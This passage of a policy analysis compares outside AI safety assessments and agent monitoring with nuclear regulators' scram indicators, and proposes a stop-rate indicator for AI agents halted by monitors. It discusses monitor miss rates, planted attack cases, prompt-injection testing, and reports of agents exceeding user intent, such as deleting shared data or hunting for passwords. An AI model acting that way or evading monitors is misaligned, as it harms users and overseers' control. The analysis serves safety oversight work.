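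Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic had more formal control over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because its agreement with the reviewers let it block publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far less confidential material to reveal.

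The results were different when METR had more access, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the speedup.

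A British House of Commons committee then asked for the full report on November 27. The head of Anthropic's UK office refused in a letter on December 4 because the missing material could speed up other developers, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee.

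This is a weaker position than a nuclear regulator's. The NRC could obtain River Bend's operating logs to resolve a dispute over one scram, and publish what they showed. METR can examine sensitive evidence at Anthropic, but a legislature that wants to check METR's interpretation of that evidence has to ask the company.

### Is METR independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, is too small and has no authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

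METR's funding is less of a concern. METR says it is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It has also published that Anthropic may have crossed one of its own thresholds, which is some evidence of independence. Gyges's criticism came a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which answer part of it by ruling out a veto.

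The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses, and METR cannot order Anthropic to fix anything or stop using a model. NRC inspectors have a legal right to be at a plant, and their agency can shut it down. METR therefore resembles a bank examiner more in its access than in its powers.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on those organizations' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

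| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
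| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no pay |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's limits. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff involved, and they will not have employee-like access. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

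*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction could matter a good deal because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down.

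Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give assessors the same access as employees. Transluce's description of its own access supports that argument. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, a comparison that seems fair given who will mainly use its findings.

### Which parts of the nuclear arrangement exist?

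AI oversight includes event reports and outside assessors, but the reports mostly cover rare disasters and the assessors are there by agreement. No law or agreement described here requires an assessor to look more closely when a measure crosses a set threshold. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, a fourth scram within a full year of operation triggers a mandatory inspection.

AI developers do not report a common rate either. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned and how many appeals it has processed, and OpenAI describes the misuse campaigns it has disrupted. But a rise in bans could mean more misuse, more users or better detection, and the companies have no shared definition of what to count or what to divide it by. They also have not agreed on a common threshold or on an automatic response when a company crosses it.

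At least one company has data that could be used to calculate a rate. METR's access at OpenAI includes the monitoring records for the training run it is studying, and Apollo will see behavior that the company's monitors have flagged. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of how well those monitors work. The records could help show how often a safeguard has to act, and the assessment could help show how often it fails to act when it should.

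## Designing a comparable indicator for AI safeguards

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and changing files without anyone approving each step. A separate program, the monitor, watches the agent, and either the monitor or a person can halt it. Each halt counts as a demand and is the closest thing in AI to a scram, because a safeguard outside the agent cuts its work short.

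An indicator built on these stops requires four choices that the NRC also had to make. The figures in the AI column are invented.

| Choice | Reactor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unplanned scram of a critical reactor, automatic or manual | Unplanned stop of a working agent, by a monitor or a person |
| Exposure | 7,000 critical hours | 10,000 agent-hours |
| First threshold | Above 3.0, based on the industry's record | Above 6.0, based on a trial with 40 deployments |
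| Response | Supplemental inspection | Outside review with a fixed scope and deadline |

The last row is the most useful one to borrow. The NRC decided what a white reading would lead to before it knew which reactors would have one.

### Which stops count

The indicator can't count every intervention by a safeguard, because there would be far too many to investigate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, checks potentially risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocks actions such as deleting shared data on a vague instruction or searching for passwords the user never mentioned. The agent usually then finds another way to do the task, so a single block is more like a routine adjustment of the control rods than a scram. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running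 auto mode in production* that about 10 percent of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block. If those sessions averaged an hour, that would be at least 1,000 blocks per 10,000 agent-hours.

Auto mode also has a rarer event that fits better. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must go back to asking a person for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If no person is available, the software ends the process. A workable indicator would therefore count each time a monitor or a person halts an agent mid-task because of what it is doing or about to do, and the agent can't continue until a person decides.

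The indicator would not count stops during planned tests or an agent's pauses to ask a question. People also interrupt agents for reasons that don't signal danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that people interrupt Claude to supply missing technical context, among other reasons.

California's rules for self-driving cars show the problem with defining an indicator too broadly. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes control from the software. These reports were not designed for comparing companies, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The department adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted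 autonomous vehicle regulations*). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it removed disengagement reports, which had included routine and precautionary takeovers, because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules count a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the software from driving reliably.

The California DMV also proposed counting hard braking, defined as deceleration of more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second that slows the car by at least 3 meters per second. An instrument can apply that definition without human judgment. Stops of AI agents have no equivalent measurement, so whoever defines them will need something like the NRC's process for settling disputes.

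False alarms are the hardest case. The NRC counts scrams on false signals because even a needless scram disturbs the plant. That reason is weaker for AI, where a needless stop usually only delays the agent's user, so California's narrower definition looks attractive. However, that definition requires someone to decide which alarms were false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. If false alarms did not count, a user could remove an event from the count by clicking "continue".

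Users are also poor judges of danger. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine ones they were approving, and only 13.6 percent caught it. The better rule is to count every stop when it happens and let outside reviewers identify the false alarms later. The company would then publish the total number of stops and the number of false alarms.

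Stops by people should also count, for the same reason that manual scrams do. The dispute over manual scrams suggests writing down in advance when a person must stop the agent.

### Measuring exposure

An agent-hour is an hour in which one agent is working on a task and able to act. Time spent waiting for a person doesn't count, just as a reactor accumulates no critical hours while it is shut down. If an agent starts five helpers, each helper adds its own hours.

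*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can seem very safe or quite dangerous depending on the unit used. The chance of harm from one interaction may be tiny, while the chance of harm from at least one interaction during the year is much higher. Nine stops in 12,000 agent-hours is one stop every 1,333 hours, or one in about 133,000 actions if the agent takes 100 actions an hour. Anyone who sets a threshold must therefore choose the unit first and keep to it.

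Agent-hours measure activity less consistently than critical hours, because a newer model may do in ten minutes what an older one did in an hour. If it attempts the same number of dangerous actions per task, its hourly stop rate will be six times as high. A company could also lower its hourly rate by running agents on trivial work to add hours, whereas no reactor can log more than 8,760 hours in a year. Counting actions instead would correct for differences in speed, but a company could then lower its rate by splitting the same work into more actions. Hours are still the simpler choice, and reviewers could check them against the number of actions and tasks.

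The indicator also needs a minimum exposure. The NRC's minimum of 2,400 hours prevents one scram from turning a reactor white. With a threshold of 6, a minimum of 1,667 agent-hours would prevent one stop from turning a deployment white, but two stops in 2,000 hours would still give a rate of 10. A deployment with a long-run rate of 3 would have a 12 percent chance of turning white by chance at 2,000 hours. At 5,000 hours, a deployment would need four stops to turn white, and the probability would fall to about 7 percent. The example below uses a minimum of 5,000 hours.

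A minimum number of hours is not enough on its own, because 1,000 agents can log 5,000 hours in an afternoon. If they are all running the same model on the same job, a single fault could cause every stop. Also requiring a minimum period of operation, such as 30 days, would make that less likely.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Forty companies use agents to maintain software, with similar permissions and similar monitors. For a trial year, each company reports its stops and agent-hours. Thirty-eight deployments have rates of 5.8 or lower, and the other two have rates of 6.9 and 8.3. The organizers set the first threshold at 6, which leaves 95 percent of the deployments green, as the NRC's rule for setting the white threshold did for reactors. They then write down the response to crossing it and start the official count.

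In the first official year, Deployment A has nine stops in 12,000 agent-hours:

9 × 10,000 / 12,000 = 7.5

The rate is above 6, so the deployment is white. Seven stops would have given 5.8, and the eighth took it over the threshold. If stops were independent, a deployment with a long-run rate of 3 would have nine or more in that period only about 1 percent of the time. But if all 40 deployments were this size and had that long-run rate, about one a year would turn white by chance, so the response should be an inquiry, not a penalty.

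A separate indicator covers stops that came late. An agent's stop is late if the harmful action had already taken effect, or if somebody had to do more than halt the agent, such as restoring files or canceling a password. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the chemical industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), similarly divides demands on safety systems into those in which the systems worked and those in which at least one failed.

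The NRC's complications indicator turns white at the second event in four quarters, regardless of how many hours the reactor was critical. A fixed count would be unfair to large agent deployments, which can log far more hours than small ones. In this example, the late-stop indicator turns white when a deployment has at least two late stops and more than one per 10,000 agent-hours.

| Deployment | Agent-hours | Stops | Stop rate | Late stops | Late-stop rate | Result |
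|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 9 | 7.5 | 1 | 0.8 | White for stops |
| B | 10,000 | 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.0 | White for late stops |
| C | 3,000 | 2 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | Not rated, too few hours |

Deployment B would look better than most on the stop rate alone. But its safeguards acted too late twice, which may be more worrying than A's nine stops.

### The response

In this example, the company running Deployment A has 30 days to give two outside reviewers the records of all nine stops and its analysis of the causes. The reviewers spend two weeks checking whether the stops share a cause, whether the company's other agents have the same weakness, and whether the proposed fixes are likely to work. The company may not give the agent new permissions until the reviewers are satisfied, even if the rate falls below 6 in the meantime. These terms resemble the NRC's supplemental inspection for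 a reactor in Column 2.

Agreeing on this beforehand matters because a company has more reason to dispute a rule once it knows the result. Entergy asked the NRC to count two of Grand Gulf's scrams as one, but only after the plant's fifth scram of the year. If the scope and deadline are already written down, the company can still dispute whether a stop counts, but it can't negotiate what happens next.

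Auto mode already has a small version of such a response. Its limits of three consecutive blocks and 20 in total are fixed before a session starts and apply only to that session. The proposed indicator would apply the same idea to a whole deployment over a year.

In 2026, OpenAI staff using a new long-running model internally saw unwanted behavior that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a new monitor, and then restored limited access. This was a sensible response, and a numerical trigger might not have produced it any sooner. But without one, the company decided on each step after seeing the events, so outsiders could not have known beforehand what it would do.

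No law now requires the review in this example, so the companies would have to agree to it, perhaps in their contracts with the developer or with an outside assessor. They could also agree on how to use the results. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organizations turn near misses into new tests, design changes and guidance for operators.

### Why there is only one threshold

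The NRC based the yellow and red scram thresholds on the risk added by extra scrams. Doing the same for AI would require knowing how much added risk is tolerable and how likely a demand is to end in severe harm, and nobody has settled either number.

One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it sets no tolerable probability for such harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes closer to the NRC's method by basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for hacking, with important uncertainties, but for biological risk it still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

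To see how much the missing probability matters, take a deployment that runs 10,000 agent-hours a year and normally has two stops. Suppose that the monitor detects every demand, so that stops and demands are equal. The second threshold is then

usual stops + tolerable added risk / chance of severe harm per demand

The table uses the NRC's figure for yellow, an added 1 in 100,000 a year, and then a tolerance 100 times as high.

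| Chance of severe harm per demand | Extra stops that add 1 in 100,000 | Second threshold | Second threshold if 1 in 1,000 is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 12 | 1,002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 3 | 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 2.001 | 2.1 |

With the NRC's tolerance, the allowed increase ranges from ten stops to a thousandth of a stop. In every row but the first, the second threshold is below the first threshold of 6, so the second warning would come before the first. The reactor models also disagreed, but at NEI's twelve plants the yellow threshold ranged only from 4.5 to 70 scrams a year.

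Experience can rule out the highest probabilities in the table. If 1 in 100 stops led to severe harm, 40 such deployments with a combined 80 stops a year would average 0.8 severe events a year, which people would notice. After 300 stops without severe harm, or almost four years at that rate, one could be about 95 percent confident that the chance per stop was below 1 in 100. To show in the same way that it was below 1 in 1,000,000, one would need about three million stops without severe harm.

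Nuclear analysts avoid this wait by estimating the probability of each step in an accident separately. For an AI agent, the equivalent steps would be the monitor missing a dangerous action, the action being capable of severe harm, and nobody reversing it in time. Tests give some idea of the first probability, but the other two depend on where the agent works and what it can access.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the obstacles in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts. The nuclear method depends on analysts being able to list the ways a system might fail, which they can't do reliably for a general-purpose AI system. Incident records often lack detail, and companies have reasons to report selectively. Most current risk models are also built as if their inputs were independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Experts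 can supply estimates where data are missing, but they struggle without any data to calibrate against.

A single average might mislead even if someone could estimate it, because demands differ so much. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combines the rates at which models refuse harmful requests with estimates of how often users make such requests. The refusal rates were all above 80 percent, but the estimated exposure was about 7 in 100,000 queries for hateful content and 1.15 in 100 for violence and extremism, a difference of more than 160 times before accounting for the severity of harm.

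For now, the indicator should have only green and white bands. The NRC did the same with unplanned power changes, which it could not tie directly to risk. It also had no usable data when it set a threshold for how many emergency workers take part in drills, so it chose 80 percent by judgment. Some inspectors thought that was too generous, and the agency agreed to test the figure in its pilot program. One provisional threshold is therefore a reasonable start, as long as reviewers can also investigate a single serious stop at a deployment rated green.

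### Models that last only weeks

The NRC's four-quarter window works because a reactor changes little in a year. A developer may replace an agent's model after a few weeks, and Jackson and colleagues note that rapid gains in capability can suddenly change the probability of harm. Stops recorded under the old model may be poor evidence about the new one. But if the count restarted with every new model, a company could clear a bad record by installing an update.

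The best fix is to keep two rates. The first follows one deployment through every change of model and shows how well the company manages its agents. The second follows one model version across all the deployments that use it. If each of the 40 deployments logs 1,000 agent-hours a month and a version lasts six weeks, no single deployment gets more than about 1,500 hours with that version, which is too few for a rating, but all 40 together get about 60,000.

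At a normal rate of 2 stops per 10,000 hours, a version that ran for about 60,000 hours would have about 12 stops. If reviewers treated 20 or more stops as a warning, they would wrongly flag about 2 percent of versions with a normal rate and detect a doubled rate about 80 percent of the time. The NRC similarly pooled small numbers when it combined three planned measures of emergency drills, because a typical site would have only about 60 opportunities a year across all three.

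This fix comes late, however, because the developer is replacing the version by the time the 60,000 hours are complete. When a model has been in use for only a few days, a stop count cannot help much, and the evidence has to come from tests and close supervision.

### Too few comparable operators

The American Petroleum Institute (API) has a standard for safety indicators at refineries and chemical plants. According to an extract on GlobalSpec, a standards catalog, a statistically valid indicator needs a consistent definition, a minimum amount of data, a normalization factor such as hours, and a relatively consistent group of reporters. The design above can meet the first three requirements but may not meet the fourth.

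The chemical industry doubts that demands on safety systems can be compared even between chemical plants. API's *Recommended Practice 754* places such measures in a tier for internal use at individual sites, not nationwide reporting, and the CCPS calls that tier too specific to each facility for benchmarking. US power reactors all do the same job, and most use one of two basic designs. By contrast, one AI agent may edit a website while another manages payments, so the same stop rate would not indicate the same level of danger.

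Companies could make the comparison fairer by grouping deployments with similar tasks and permissions. They could also compare each deployment with its own past. Finding forty comparable deployments seems plausible for software maintenance but perhaps not for agents that run laboratory equipment.

Even a large group may depend on a few developers. If all 40 deployments use the same model, one defect could raise every rate at once. Under a fixed threshold, many deployments would turn white together, which would reveal the problem. Recalculating the threshold each year to leave 95 percent green would hide it. When a system is the only one of its kind, such as a developer's internal research agents, reviewers have no group from which to derive a norm and would have to rely on the system's own history and their judgment.

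### Deliberate misuse

The scram indicator assumes that nobody is trying to cause scrams, and the NRC treats security as a separate area. But some users try to make AI agents cause harm. One such user could trigger dozens of stops in an afternoon, so the rate would depend more on that user's persistence than on the company's performance. A rival could push Deployment A into the white band by provoking eight stops.

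A separate misuse count would help. It could treat all attempts by one person or group as a single event and leave the company's color unaffected. The NRC does not publish its security indicator, to avoid giving adversaries useful information. AI companies could likewise show the misuse count to assessors without publishing it.

This prevents one persistent user from dominating the total, but it doesn't solve the larger problem that people who misuse a system, unlike a failing pump, can adapt. A falling count could mean that fewer people are trying or that more are succeeding unnoticed, and no counting rule can show which.

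Tests by invited attackers provide different evidence. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 ways of misleading agents through the material they read, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is good evidence about those kinds of attack, but not about how often anyone tries them or how well a new kind would work.

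### Demands that nobody detects

If a reactor needs to scram and doesn't, its instruments will usually show the operators that something is wrong, but a dangerous action that an agent's monitor misses may leave no obvious sign. The stop rate therefore covers only the cases where a person or monitor detected the need to stop. A low rate could mean that the agent behaves well or that the monitor is missing most of what it should catch.

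Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any action that nobody noticed.

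Human oversight has gaps too. The Decoder reports that people had some form of oversight over 87 percent of an agent's tool calls in simple tasks but only 67 percent in complex ones. If complex tasks are also more dangerous, the count of human stops will be least complete for the most dangerous tasks.

The best fix is to plant test cases and count how many the safeguard catches. Apollo Research did this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. A known miss rate allows a rough correction for the cases a safeguard misses. If a monitor catches 83 percent of planted cases and all nine of Deployment A's stops were genuine, the deployment probably had about 11 demands.

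The correction works only if real demands resemble the planted ones, and Anthropic warns that its 7 percent does not apply to ordinary use. Reviewers could also read a random sample of sessions without stops, but this is inefficient. If the monitor missed two demands in 12,000 agent-hours, a reviewer who read 120 hours would have a 2 percent chance of finding either. No correction exists for dangers that nobody has thought to test.

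### Changes to the safeguard

A company can change its monitor at any time, which may change the stop rate even though the agent is no more or less dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Suppose that a deployment has ten such commands per 10,000 agent-hours and that every one the safeguard catches becomes a stop. The stop rate would be about 1.4 (green) with human review and 8.9 (white) with auto mode. The deployment would be much safer with auto mode but would get a worse color, even though the agent behaved the same. The CCPS similarly observes that a rise in near-miss reports can be a good sign when a company has just started collecting them.

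The false alarm rate also depends on the safeguard. Auto mode's classifier first applies a quick filter, which Anthropic found would alone block 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second check reduces that to 0.4 percent. OpenAI made its new monitor deliberately cautious and later adjusted it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions, so a fall in its stop rate would not necessarily mean that the model had improved.

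This also creates a worse incentive than the one in the manual-scram dispute. A company whose count of AI stops is near the threshold could lower the monitor's sensitivity and leave it there, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing. A reactor's operating limits, by contrast, are part of its license.

The company can partly correct for a change in safeguards by running the old and new versions on the same recorded work. If the old monitor would have stopped four of the 12 cases that the new one stops, a threefold rise in the stop rate after the switch would be no cause for alarm. But with only 12 cases, the true ratio of new stops to old could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 10. OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases under its new safeguards, although the model did not always repeat its earlier actions.

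Reviewers should also see what share of planted cases the safeguard catches. If the stop rate falls while the catch rate holds steady, the agent is probably causing fewer demands. If both fall, the safeguard has probably weakened. The planted cases have to be secret, or the company could tune the monitor to them. Apollo's final test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Both corrections may be inadequate after a change as large as replacing human review with a classifier. The old threshold would no longer reflect normal results, and the companies would need a new trial to set another. Until then, the deployment would have no color, which a company with poor results might welcome. The outside review should therefore continue through any change of safeguard, and a company that changes its monitor while close to the threshold should have to explain why.
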